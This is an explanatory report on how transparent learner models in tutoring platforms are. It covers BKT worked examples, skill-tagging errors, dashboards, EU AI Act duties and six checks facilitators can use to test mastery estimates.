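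One trainee put a student's mastery at 30%, saw that such a student would have got everything wrong, and began to doubt the estimate. The system shows the single most likely set of answers, which is easy to mistake for the expected result. If a mastery of 30% means a 0.3 chance of answering each of three questions correctly, the most likely set is all three wrong, with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34. The student would still get at least one right about two times in three, so one right answer was no reason to give up the 30% estimate. Another trainee could not see why a student with every answer right had a mastery of only 70%, and a third was unsure what had changed after entering an estimate.

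Experienced teachers may be harder to sway. Wei and colleagues had earlier interviewed seven working teachers. All seven wanted to know how a system reached its results, and six said they would challenge it when it contradicted their own judgement, but nobody tested whether they would. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied tutoring decisions made with AI support and found that explanations can improve performance under certain conditions, particularly for novices. It also warns that people may rely on the AI too much or too little, and that explanations take time. A tool that helps a trainee could therefore do little for an experienced facilitator.

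### Testing whether people can read a model

Khalid and colleagues could not tell whether their teachers had understood the graphs. A project at the University of Illinois tested understanding directly, using a neural network that detects "gaming the system". Students game the system when they try to succeed by exploiting the software, for instance by guessing or extracting answers from the hints. The network has a list of patterns, each covering up to three consecutive actions, and flags a student when any pattern fully matches. A person with the list can apply the patterns by hand.

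Pinto, Paquette and Bosch, in *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks for Learner Modeling*, planned a study with two kinds of question. In forward simulation, people see a student's actions and predict whether the model will flag them. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the model's answer and pick the one change to the actions that would reverse it. Both tasks have right answers, so a good impression of the model is not enough to do well on them. They planned to recruit 100 people, vary the number of patterns participants had to read, and compare participants' confidence with their accuracy.

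*Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection* (Pinto, 2025) reports that education researchers could accurately predict the model's outputs and say how to change them, whether or not they had experience with machine learning. This is good evidence that a neural learner model can be made readable, but the participants were researchers, and the test may have been easier than real use in one way and harder in another. In the version described in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024), the features were labelled v01 to v24 instead of by name. Participants could therefore succeed by matching coloured squares on a grid without knowing what the model was for, and they had no meaningful labels to help or mislead them.

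Someone can also read a model correctly and still make bad decisions with it. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) reports that a version of its network with 132 patterns agreed with an expert's labels about as well as 13 patterns researchers had drawn up with an expert (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.319 against 0.330). The expert had labelled as gaming only 32% of the action sequences the network flagged, and 31% of those the 13 patterns flagged. A teacher who predicted every flag from the network correctly and then spoke to each flagged student about cheating would be wrong about two times in three. In the dissertation, an expert confirmed that most of the network's patterns were valid signs of gaming, so some of the apparent false alarms may be gaps in the original labels.

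### What an experiment on fuzzy rules would have to measure

None of the neuro-fuzzy studies described so far compared working teachers' decisions with and without the rules. An experiment that did so should avoid a problem in the design of Khalid and colleagues, whose three models differed in both predictions and readability. It should use the same estimates from one model and vary only the explanation shown with them. One group would see the estimate alone, another would also see the rules and their firing strengths, and a third would see the estimate with a Shapley explanation. A fourth group, given only the learner's record, would show whether the estimate helps at all.

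Teachers would first need a reading test like Pinto's, but with the real labels. With the four example rules, they might have to predict how a learner's estimate changes if the learner asks for three hints per problem instead of one. The test should also use rule sets of a realistic size, since teachers who can read four rules may not be able to read the nearly 300 in the tutor by Hostetter and colleagues.

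The decisions studied must include some where the model is wrong and the teacher has information that shows it, such as a note that the learner uses hints to check finished work. Counting correct decisions is not enough. If 5 of 20 estimates are wrong, a teacher who accepts all 20 makes 15 correct decisions. A teacher who overrules the 5 wrong estimates and 5 correct ones also makes 15, but the first teacher relies on the model too much and the second too little. The researchers would have to report separately how often teachers accepted correct estimates and how often they overruled wrong ones.

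Learners' knowledge afterwards should be measured independently of the model, or teachers will score well merely by agreeing with it. A later test without hints would do. Khalid and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Scruggs and others in which a very simple baseline predicted scores on a test after a learning game better than most knowledge-tracing estimates did, so a model's estimates and later test scores can differ considerably. The test should cover both the learners whom teachers moved on and those they held back, because extra practice takes time. In the camel experiment, the median teacher stopped several tasks after the median learner had reached mastery.

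The experiment would have to be much larger than those so far. Researchers would need about 75 independent runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in early stopping (16% versus 3%). Khalid and colleagues had 36 per model, and these were not independent because each teacher contributed three. The experiment would also have to last longer than one session. Wei and colleagues think teachers get better at judging students slowly, through long practice, and a facilitator with 30 learners may stop opening the rules after the first week. The platform's logs could show how often, and for how long, teachers still looked at the rules before overruling an estimate.

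## Where transparency is lost in working platforms

An experiment like that would test facilitators who have the rules and time to read them. On a working platform, the rules are one stage between a learner's answer and a facilitator's screen, and information can be lost before and after them. The example below uses Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) because a reader can check every number. It follows one answer, with the standard settings from a working tutor (start 0.25, learn 0.2, guess 0.2, slip 0.1).

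A learner has answered two questions on multiplying fractions correctly, so the estimate for that skill is 0.92. In the next question, each cake takes 3/4 of a cup of flour, and the learner has to work out how many cakes 6 cups will make. The learner answers 4½ instead of 8, and the estimate drops to 0.68.

### Tasks with the wrong skill tag

The learner correctly multiplied 6 by 3/4 to get 4½, but the problem calls for division. The question writer had tagged it "multiplying fractions" because the worked solution turns 6 ÷ 3/4 into 6 × 4/3. The learner model therefore lowered its estimate of a skill that the learner had just used correctly.

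If the question had been tagged "dividing fractions", the estimate for multiplying would have stayed at 0.92, one right answer short of mastery. At 0.68, the learner needs two right answers, after which the tutor records multiplying fractions as mastered at 0.99. No estimate then reflects the learner's trouble with division. A facilitator who recalculates the 0.68 will find no error, because the rule is sound and only the skill map is wrong.

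Such tags are partly a matter of opinion, even among specialists. For *ConceptKT* (2026), three experts in mathematics education used a list of 55 concepts to tag 4,048 records of students' work, marking which concepts each problem tested and which ones the student's errors showed to be missing. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.68 on the concepts tested and 0.63 on the missing ones, where 1 would be complete agreement. Majority votes settled most of the differences, so the finished table has one answer per problem and doesn't show where the experts disagreed.

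The cake question also illustrates a more systematic problem. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) warns that experts may have an idealised picture of their subject and overlook what beginners find hard. Dividing by 3/4 and multiplying by 4/3 are the same operation to an expert, but a beginner has to notice that the problem calls for division before the equivalence helps. *Automated Generation and Tagging of Knowledge Components from Multiple-Choice Questions* (2024) notes that course creators' labels can also be incorrect or worded so that they misrepresent the skill. When a language model's labels differed from the creators', the researchers therefore asked three experts to choose between them instead of assuming the creators' label was right.

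Language models make tagging cheaper, but different models can assign different labels to the same item. In *LearnOpt* (2026), two small models with identical instructions sorted 74 exam questions into categories such as elimination, and gave the same label to only 50 of them. Stronger models may agree more often, but they could agree on wrong labels, and the study had no human labels for comparison. *From Learning Resources to Competencies* (2026) reports that results in earlier work depended on the language and the list of skills, and that people must validate automatic tags. A platform that sells a translated version of its course should therefore not assume that automatic tagging works equally well in the new language.

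Careful work can produce a good map. For *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), experts tagged the questions of three physics tests, and a statistical model then used students' answers to flag tags that looked doubtful. Three coders reviewed each suggestion and changed a tag only if all three agreed. Few tags needed changing. But the set of questions was fixed and three people were available to check it, and VanLehn noted that most developers lack the resources for such studies.

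Researchers have also tried to automate the check. *Automated Knowledge Component Generation for Interpretable Knowledge Tracing in Coding Problems* (2025) tested machine-made skill tags for programming exercises by plotting errors against practice, and errors generally declined as they should. But a language model had also decided which skill each faulty program lacked, and the researchers left a formal human evaluation of those decisions to future work. If both models misunderstood what an exercise tests in the same way, the curve could look fine even though the tags were wrong.

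### One percentage for different records

The facilitator's dashboard reduces the inference to a bar at 68%. A learner who has answered one question, and got it right, is also shown at 68%, because one right answer raises the starting estimate from 0.25 to 0.68. The facilitator can't tell from the bar which learner has made a revealing mistake and which has barely begun.

The bar shows the probability that the learner has the skill, but a facilitator could also easily take it for a score, since our learner got two questions out of three right, which is 67%. The learner with one right answer has a score of 100% but a lower probability of having the skill. The two also differ at the top of the scale. According to the model, a learner at 99% will answer only 89% of questions correctly, because even people who have the skill slip one time in ten.

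Showing estimates as colours loses more information. If the platform shows every estimate from 0.5 to 0.95 in amber, the learner stays amber when the estimate falls from 0.92 to 0.68 after the cake question, and the facilitator would not see the change.

Transparency can be lost even when the model is readable. The dashboard in *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* displays estimates from performance factors analysis, whose weights anyone can inspect. Yet the study started from the finding that people often need further explanation to understand such a display and act on it. *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable* (2025) describes how a dashboard can be a black box for students, who may not know how the platform collected and analysed the data or why it recommends something.

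Written explanations are one remedy. The 12 experts who compared them for the performance factors dashboard tended, on average, to prefer a language model's explanations to a human teacher's. This finding is about preference, and a language model given only the skill name and the 0.68 would repeat the wrong tag in a clear paragraph about multiplying fractions.

Zapata-Rivera and Arslan recommend a plainer structure that connects each claim about a learner to the evidence for it, including the answers themselves. In the example, clicking the bar would open the three questions and the learner's responses. Many mathematics teachers would recognise 4½ at once as 6 × 3/4. They would learn more from the responses than from the four parameters, without needing to know anything about BKT.

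### When the explained part does not decide

A facilitator who understands the 0.68 estimate may still not know why the tutor set this learner a long word problem on ratios, because the estimate may have had little to do with the choice. In the equation tutor that Xia and colleagues analysed, problems chosen for other skills also contained division steps, so even a perfect explanation of the division estimate would not have shown why the tutor gave learners those steps.

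In the probability tutor Pyrenees, the reasons shown to students did not come from the network that chose the suggestions, so a teacher reading them would not have learned why a suggestion was chosen. Zapata-Rivera and Arslan expect recommendations to be generally harder to explain than scores, because the models behind them may draw on evidence from several sources. They add that users may need extra support to understand how such a model uses the data and what its limits are.

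Language-model tutors reduce transparency further. A developer can add a conversational tutor to an existing learner model by inserting the learner model's estimate into the language model's prompt, along with the question, the learner's answer and the conversation so far. The facilitator can then read the estimate and the tutor's reply, but cannot tell whether or how the estimate affected the reply.

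A language model may even diagnose a mistake better than the learner model does. Given the answer 4½, a capable one could well spot that the learner multiplied where division was needed, and explain division. This helps the learner, but the platform now holds two different diagnoses of the same mistake. The bar on the dashboard still points to multiplication, and the better diagnosis is in a chat transcript that the facilitator may never open.

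The replies also affect the estimate. BKT with these settings assumes that a learner without the skill gets a question right one time in five. If the tutor's hint nearly gives the answer, that learner might be right nine times in ten, as often as a learner who has the skill, so a right answer is no evidence of having it. The table shows how two right answers after such hints affect the estimate of 0.68, with the standard guess rate and with one that allows for the help.

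| | Guess rate 0.2 (standard) | Guess rate 0.9 (allows for the hint) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hints | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| After one right answer | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| After two right answers | 0.99 | 0.80 |

With the standard rate, the tutor marks the skill as mastered and stops teaching it. The remaining rise in the right-hand column comes only from the model's assumption that every task teaches something. A platform can avoid the error by recording help and discounting the answers that follow it. However, the developer has to decide how much help a free-form conversation contained, which is much harder than counting clicks on a hint button. None of the studies described so far measured how closely a language-model tutor's replies follow the estimate it receives, or how often its help inflates that estimate.

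### What the vendor keeps to itself

A facilitator needs the tag, the four parameters and the list of answers to reproduce the 0.68. They also need the mastery threshold and the rule for choosing tasks to understand what the platform does next. Even a school that knows its platform uses BKT may not know the settings, or whether they differ from skill to skill.

Updates make this worse. Suppose the vendor refits the model to new data and raises the guess rate for multiplying fractions from 0.2 to 0.3. The same three answers now give 0.57 instead of 0.68, so the learner's bar falls by eleven points although the learner has not answered any more questions. The new setting may well be better, but a facilitator who does not know about the change will look for the cause in the learner, perhaps in a bad week or a forgotten topic.

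A repair can also overturn advice to teachers. After removing duplicated rows from their records, Padi and colleagues had to withdraw their advice on spaced review, and they published the correction with their reasons. A school learns of a similar repair to its own platform only if the vendor announces it. The studies described so far did not compare what vendors tell schools with how their platforms work, so they cannot show how often repairs go unannounced.

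Vendors have some legitimate reasons to withhold information. Published rules are easier for competitors to copy and for learners to game, as the behaviour of the students who guarded their skill bars suggests. Neither reason applies to the date of an update, the value of the threshold or the tag on a question, which a vendor could easily show to facilitators.

### Thirty learners and one lesson

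A facilitator with 30 learners and 20 skills has 600 estimates to monitor. Teachers in the camel experiment took about 7.5 seconds per decision, with no class waiting. At that pace, looking at each estimate once would take about 75 minutes, which is longer than most lessons and would leave no time to open the evidence or talk to anyone.

Facilitators therefore have to work by exception, starting with the learners the dashboard marks in red. This is sensible, but it means the model's errors partly determine which errors a person will find. If the model underestimates a learner, the low bar attracts attention and the facilitator may discover that the learner is fine. An overestimate turns the bar green, so the facilitator has least reason to check learners like the one who reached 0.99 on multiplying fractions with the tutor's help but still cannot tell when to divide.

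Better explanations do not solve this, because teachers are unlikely to open the explanation of an estimate that looks fine. A platform could help by marking green estimates that rest on few answers or on answers given with a lot of help. The experiments on teachers' decisions described earlier were too short and involved too few learners to measure how teaching a full class affects a teacher's willingness to check what an estimate is based on.

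### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use, so a learner model is not exempt from the Act's duties just because it is readable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives assessment bodies a list of technologies that includes expert systems and other symbolic AI alongside machine learning.

Annex III of the Act names four "high-risk" uses in education:

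- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes;
- assessing the level of education that somebody will receive;
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The clause on learning outcomes, which Media and Learning (2026) reproduces, includes outcomes that "are used to steer the learning process". Taken literally, this wording covers every adaptive tutor. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interprets the clause as covering only evaluation that feeds into a final decision, such as a grade or qualification. The draft expressly excludes adaptive systems that adjust difficulty, intelligent tutors that give feedback, and platforms that inform teachers about progress.

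How teachers use a tutor's output can make the tutor high-risk. One of the draft's high-risk examples is a learning assistant that reports each student's strengths and weaknesses after every unit, where the teacher also uses the reports for end-of-term grades. A practice tutor outside the high-risk class could thus fall inside it if it were also meant to inform grades, even if its estimate of 0.68 stayed the same.

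The high-risk boundary is still hard to draw for mastery learning. The draft also classes as high-risk any system that determines which level of course, programme or training module a learner should take next, even though teachers may override it. A tutor that decides when a learner moves to the next unit does something similar on a smaller scale, and the draft does not define when a unit becomes a module. The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025) had focused on the education clause when it asked the Commission to clarify the scope. Vendors of high-risk tutors are also unlikely to benefit from the Act's exemptions for minor, preparatory tasks, because these do not apply to systems that profile people, and a learner model is almost by definition a profile.

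For a high-risk system, the Act divides duties between the provider, here the vendor, and the deployer, here the school. Article 13 requires the vendor to supply instructions for use and to make the system transparent enough for the school to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it, including by disregarding or reversing its recommendations. These articles would address much of the vendor's silence described above, but only for tutoring systems in the high-risk class.

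The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page, on the Commission's help site, lists the school's duties. The school must follow the system's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell learners that the system is involved in decisions about them. Where the school controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty might extend to teachers who write and tag their own tasks. The article sets no limit on how many learners one person may oversee, so a school that appoints one well-trained facilitator for 200 learners could still have to argue over whether that person has the "necessary support".

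According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right to an explanation covers only decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person must also consider the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. The deployer then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a school moved our learner to a lower mathematics set partly because of the tutor's estimates, it would have to say so and give its main reasons. The article doesn't mention skill tags or parameters, so the school could probably meet the duty without anybody discovering that the cake question had the wrong tag. Being given another exercise on fractions would hardly count as a significant effect, so the right would probably not cover it.

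The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a separate right to information about automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this right takes precedence and that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR gives no explanation. The GDPR applies to tutors in any risk class, but its rule on automated decisions covers only those made solely by automated means and with similarly serious effects. A tutor's choice of the next task would rarely qualify, and a teacher's decision that merely took the estimate into account would often not count as solely automated.

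Most of the AI Act's duties on AI tutors do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that one standard for high-risk systems had been published by then and the rest were still in development.

| Provision | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
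| Article 4 | Vendors and schools take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the risk class | In force |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Vendors give schools usable information and allow for human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Schools oversee and monitor the system, keep logs and inform learners | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Schools explain significant decisions | In force since 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect |

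It is unclear whether a learner can already use Article 86 to demand an explanation. The amendment does not name that article, and the law firm Steptoe points out that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates. But a learner's claim would depend on education systems being classified as high-risk, and the amendment postpones the rules for that classification until December 2027.

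Older platforms may stay outside the Act even longer. A high-risk system already on the market by that date comes under the Act only if the vendor later changes the design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private training company could therefore keep using an old tutor indefinitely without these duties, and changing the tutor's guess rate would probably not count as significant.

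## What a facilitator can check

A facilitator can test much of a learner model's work without waiting for a vendor or regulator. Six checks are worth making, roughly in the order below. The first three examine how the platform arrived at an estimate, and each takes a few minutes per learner. The last three compare estimates with what learners can do, which takes longer but requires no access to the model.

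The learner from the four-rule example, whose estimate of 0.681 is just below the 0.7 threshold, is a good test case. Suppose this learner's accuracy of 0.7 comes from 14 right answers out of 20, with one hint per problem.

### 1. Read the recorded answers and their skill tags

For this check, the platform has to show the learner's recent tasks and answers, and the skill it tagged each task with. The facilitator reads the wrong answers first and decides which skill each task requires before looking at its tag.

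One wrong tag can change the result in a borderline case. If one of the example learner's six wrong answers belongs to another skill, the accuracy is 14 out of 19, or 0.737. The estimate then rises to 0.725, which is above the threshold, if hints still average one per problem. A facilitator can also use the list to spot answers that somebody else gave on the learner's account, or to see that the estimate is based on very little work.

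The check is weaker when the skill map is too coarse. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on language-model tutors, warns that estimates can then be consistent with each other and still be educationally wrong. If a platform has a single skill called "fractions", a learner who can add fractions but not divide them gets a middling estimate that describes neither ability. Every tag is correct, so the facilitator will notice the problem only by comparing the learner's answers on the two kinds of task. Experts often disagree about tags, so it is sensible to ask a colleague before reporting one as wrong.

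### 2. Read the rule or the parameters

A facilitator can make this check only if the vendor discloses the rules or parameters, including the numbers behind words such as "few". For the example learner, the four rules would give an estimate of 0.775 with no hints, so asking for hints lowers the estimate by 0.094 and keeps it below 0.7. A facilitator who has seen the learner use hints to check finished work has a good reason to overrule the estimate. If the learner opens a hint before trying anything, the rule is probably right for that learner.

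An accuracy of 0.716 would also have been enough, so wrong answers explain the learner's shortfall equally well. A facilitator cannot tell from the rules which of the two explanations to act on.

With Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), the facilitator can check whether the four parameters suit the tasks. A guess rate of 0.25 is plausible for questions with four options, but suspicious where learners type in a number. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, fitted BKT to records from Rori, a mathematics tutor that works through chat messages in seven African countries. They restricted guess and slip rates to between 0.01 and 0.3 to prevent nonsensical estimates. If a vendor sets such limits, a value exactly at the limit is worth asking about, because the best fit may lie beyond it.

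A post-hoc explanation is a poor substitute for the rule, and Zapata-Rivera and Arslan advise using such explanations with caution. Even a fully disclosed rule may be wrong about learners, and a facilitator can find this out only from the later checks.

### 3. Change one input

A facilitator can change one thing in a record and see whether the estimate moves in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. If the model's rules or parameters are published, they can work out the new estimate with a calculator. Otherwise, they need a what-if function or a test account for an invented learner. They should not change a real learner's record to run this check.

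The table shows the results for the example learner.

| Change to the record | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| No hints | 0.775 |
| Three hints per problem | 0.494 |
| Six hints per problem | 0.400 |
| One more right answer (15 of 20) | 0.741 |
| One more wrong answer (13 of 20) | 0.622 |
| 16 of 20 right | 0.800 |
| 20 of 20 right | 0.800 |

Every change moves the estimate in the expected direction or leaves it unchanged. But a single answer decides whether the model counts this learner as having mastered the skill, so the facilitator should not read much into the difference between 0.681 and 0.7. The model also treats 16 and 20 right answers the same, which a facilitator may or may not find reasonable.

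Kim, Shim and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Testing of Deep Neural Network Knowledge Tracing Models*, developed a more systematic version for black-box models. They inserted, deleted or reversed one answer in a learner's record, then measured how often the predictions moved in the expected direction and how quickly the effect faded. They also noted that a wrong answer can reasonably raise an estimate, since a learner may learn from the attempt. In BKT, for example, on a hard skill with a starting estimate of 0.1 and otherwise the standard settings, a wrong first answer raises the estimate to 0.21 and a right one raises it to 0.47. A facilitator should therefore compare the estimates from the two versions of the record instead of the estimates before and after the answer.

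Black-box models that predict well on average can still be too sensitive to a single answer. Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues at the online learning provider Khan Academy trained two deep models on the answers of more than 560,000 students (*Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms*, 2025). They then reversed each student's latest answer. This typically changed the predicted probability of a correct next answer by 0.06 to 0.1 even after about 50 answers, and by more before that. The researchers concluded that a platform should not use a prediction until a student has answered at least 10 to 20 questions.

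They also invented a student who answered seven questions on ratios correctly and then seven on negative numbers wrongly. The predictions for ratios fell once the wrong answers on negative numbers began. The order of answers within one skill ought to affect predictions, because recent answers are better evidence of what a learner knows now, but an effect of order across unrelated skills like these is harder to justify. A facilitator with a test account could repeat this experiment by entering 14 answers.

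The check is most useful when a language model produces the estimates. In *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), the estimates of a small model, Llama 3-8B, often moved in the wrong direction after a student's answer, even after further training on student answer records, while those of deep knowledge tracing changed smoothly. Stronger language models may do better, and a facilitator can easily test one by entering three right answers in a row and seeing whether the estimate rises.

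A model can pass this check and still be wrong, for instance about a learner who simply stops asking for hints.

### 4. Set a few unaided questions

The facilitator gives the learner about five new questions on the skill, on paper or with hints switched off, and compares the result with the model's estimate. BKT's standard slip and guess rates (0.1 and 0.2) roughly indicate how much five questions can show.

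| Right answers out of 5 | Chance for a learner who has the skill | Chance for a learner who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 92% | 1% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% |
| 0 to 2 | 1% | 94% |

If the example learner gets four or five right, the facilitator has good grounds to overrule the estimate of 0.681 and let the learner move on. If the learner gets two or fewer right, hints probably accounted for some of the earlier success, and the estimate was, if anything, too high. A score of three is almost as likely from a learner who is ready to move on as from one who is not, so the facilitator should ask more questions.

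Real learners may also have part of a skill. Someone who answers 70% of questions correctly without help will get at least four out of five right about 53% of the time, so five questions can sort out clear cases but not borderline learners. A facilitator also can't tell from the result why it differs from the estimate, and one learner's result is very weak evidence for changing a rule.

The facilitator should also test some learners with good estimates. The deep models that Yamkovenko and colleagues tested predicted a right answer in about half of the cases where students answered wrongly. They did worst on isolated mistakes, some of which may be slips that no model could predict.

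Some platforms already separate practice from testing, but facilitators have to know what the labels mean. In ALEKS, a tutor used in schools and colleges, a "learned" topic is one a student has practised successfully, and a "mastered" topic is one the student has also shown they know in a test called a Knowledge Check, according to McGraw Hill's *What is the difference between Mastered and Learned Topics?*. Pearson's *How mastery is assessed* similarly distinguishes "Mastered-worked" from "Mastered-tested". A student who does badly on a Pearson module test keeps the "Mastered-worked" label, so a facilitator who sees only the word "mastered" could miss a failed test.

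### 5. Compare learners marked as having mastered a skill with their later work

If a facilitator gives the unaided questions to 20 learners the platform has marked as having mastered a skill, and 5 fail, the error rate is 25%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the rate among all learners marked this way is wide, from about 11% to 47%.

This is enough reason to give those five learners more practice and to test the skill again before any unit that depends on it, but not to rank the platform below another one or extend the result to other skills. If four classes pooled their results and 20 of 80 learners failed, the interval would narrow to 17% to 35%.

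Whether the result counts against the model depends on how the facilitator defines failing. Suppose the mastery threshold is 0.95 and exactly 95% of these learners have the skill. Some of those who have it will still fail because of slips. The table uses the same slip and guess rates as before.

| What counts as failing | Failures to expect among 20 learners | Chance of 5 or more failures |
|---|---|---|
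| 3 or fewer right out of 5 | 2.5 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 or fewer right out of 5 | 1.1 | 1 in 250 |

Five failures would not be very surprising under the stricter marking in the first row, even if the estimates were accurate, but under the marking in the second row they would be strong evidence that the estimates are too high. The facilitator should therefore choose the marking rule before seeing any results. The four-rule model's threshold of 0.7 is a score, not a probability, and implies no particular failure rate, so the facilitator needs this check to find out what it means.

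A facilitator who tests only the learners who passed the threshold can find only estimates that are too high. To find learners whom the platform is holding back needlessly, the facilitator also has to test some who did not pass.

The time between mastery and the test also matters, because people forget. In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues describe how ALEKS checks its decisions by including one extra question on a randomly chosen topic in each regular progress test. This question does not affect the student's result. They analysed about 1.4 million of these questions on topics that students had already completed. Students answered between 53% and 68% correctly, depending on how well they had started on the topic and how much practice the system had required. The rate was between 70% and 80% in the first days and fell to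 around 60% over the following weeks, so a wrong answer after two months is weak evidence that the student never had the skill.

The experiment also tested a higher threshold as a remedy. This required about two more actions per topic, such as answering a question or reading an explanation, and raised later success by less than three percentage points. The benefit shrank with time, though it was larger at first for students who had struggled.

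A facilitator with no time to set questions can look at how students do in the next lesson, but this is weaker evidence. On Rori, Zhang and colleagues found that students who finished a lesson with an estimate of 0.98 or more got 83% right in the next lesson, against 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. The gap fell from 14 percentage points to about 4 after they allowed for differences between students and between problems, probably because stronger students do better in any lesson.

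Retesting can help learners as well as expose errors. ASSISTments' *Students Retain Math Skill Mastery Through Reassessment and Relearning* reports a randomised trial of a feature that automatically retests skills and assigns more practice if needed. Students did better on the skills that the system had retested. Some losses are expected, though. McGraw Hill's *Progress Report*, a guide for teachers, says that losing one or a few topics at a Knowledge Check is normal, but that a student who loses a large share of new topics may need support.

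### 6. Log overrides and look for patterns

In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of teachers' and students' views of classroom AI, teachers said that they would not fully trust the AI's decisions and stressed the need to override automatic assignments. A log makes these overrides useful later if it records the learner, the skill, the estimate, what the facilitator did and why, and how the learner did afterwards.

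Suppose that 10 of a facilitator's 30 learners are still learning the language of instruction, and that 8 of the 12 estimates the facilitator raised were for these learners. If overrides were spread evenly, about 4 would be. A result this lopsided would happen by chance about one time in fifty, which is reason to suspect that the tutor is mistaking trouble with reading for trouble with mathematics. But one or two learners may account for most of the 8, or the facilitator may watch this group more closely. Giving all 10 learners unaided questions, read aloud, would help to show whether the tutor is underestimating their mathematics.

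One facilitator usually has too few learners to detect patterns in the tasks that the platform assigns. Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in education*, a report for the European Commission, suggest that tutoring systems should raise alerts themselves, for instance when girls get 30% fewer advanced tasks than boys with equal results. They also want policy-makers to establish regular fairness checks.

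An override log records where the facilitator and the model disagreed, but not who was right. In the algebra trial that Israni and colleagues analysed, students whom teachers moved on before mastery appeared to score lower on the final test, though the effect varied substantially between classrooms. But students were also much more likely to move on early, or to take units out of order, in the trial's second year, when the tutor's benefit was significantly larger. Some of these departures may therefore have been sensible and others not. To judge whether their own overrides tend to be sensible, facilitators need the log's last column, which records how the learner did afterwards.

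The log should be separate from the learner's scores. On Pearson's platform, instructors change a learner's mastery status by changing scores. Anyone who later reads the record could mistake the new score for the learner's own work.

### How the checks depend on the model

| Check | Neuro-fuzzy | BKT | Black box with post-hoc explanation | Black box alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers and tags | Yes, along with hints or times if the rules use them | Yes | Yes, but the model may not use the tags | Yes, but the model may not use the tags |
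| 2. Rule or parameters | Yes, if the rules are few and the words keep their meaning | Yes, four numbers per skill | Only the explanation, which may be unfaithful | No |
| 3. Change one input | By hand | By hand | With a what-if function or test account | With a test account |
| 4. Unaided questions | Yes, and the facilitator can trace an error to a rule | Yes, and the facilitator can trace an error to a parameter | Yes, with a possible cause to investigate | Yes, but without a cause |
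| 5. Later work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Override log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns apply only if the vendor publishes the rules or parameters. Otherwise, a facilitator cannot check a neuro-fuzzy or BKT tutor any better than a black box.

### What to ask a vendor before adoption

Each check suggests a question for the vendor:

- Can facilitators see every answer with its skill tag, and report a wrong tag?
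- What are the rules or parameters and the mastery threshold, and will the vendor announce changes to them?
- Is there a test account in which staff can enter answers and watch the estimate?
- Can facilitators switch off hints, and does the record mark answers that a learner gave with help?
- Of the learners marked as having mastered a skill, what share answer a new question correctly some weeks later, overall and for different groups of learners?
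- Can facilitators overrule an estimate without altering the learner's answers, and can they export a log of overrides?

The fifth question is the most informative, because it concerns results and applies to any kind of model. The ALEKS experiment shows that a large vendor can answer at least the first half of it. Many vendors will probably have less to offer. *Opening the Book*, a review by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, gave more than 100 educational technology companies an average score of 4 out of 16 for the transparency of their public information.

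Much of the published advice to buyers concerns other matters. USC Rossier's *Beyond Sales Pitch* and Tech & Learning's *What Schools Should Ask Before Buying An AI Tool* include questions on who owns learners' data, where the vendor stores them and whether it trains models on them. Schools need to know these things, but a vendor could answer all these questions well and still produce wrong estimates. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Quick Checklist for EdTech Decisions* (2026) comes closer to the fifth question. It suggests asking what outcome to expect from 15 minutes' use a day in one classroom, and what evidence supports that expectation.

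The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for England that support several of the questions. Under these standards, suppliers should back their claims with transparent evidence and test new versions before release. Products should also report to teachers how often learners ask the software to do their thinking for them, which would help a facilitator discount answers given with help. The standards cover generative AI, so they don't apply to a tutor that uses only BKT or fuzzy rules. AI in Education at Oxford University's *Call for Submissions* (2026) mentions a public consultation on the standards planned for autumn 2026.

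Bellas and colleagues support the checks in part. They want tutoring systems to show which data led to a task and to let teachers assign tasks by hand. But they recommend training teachers in how AI systems work in general rather than in specific products, so that schools don't come to depend on one vendor. The second check requires knowledge of one product, though a facilitator who understands what a guess rate is can look up its value on any platform. Bellas and colleagues also advise schools against systems that take teachers away from teaching. Checking every estimate for 30 learners and 20 skills would take 3,000 questions, even at five unaided questions per estimate, so a facilitator has to choose a few skills that later units depend on and test those.
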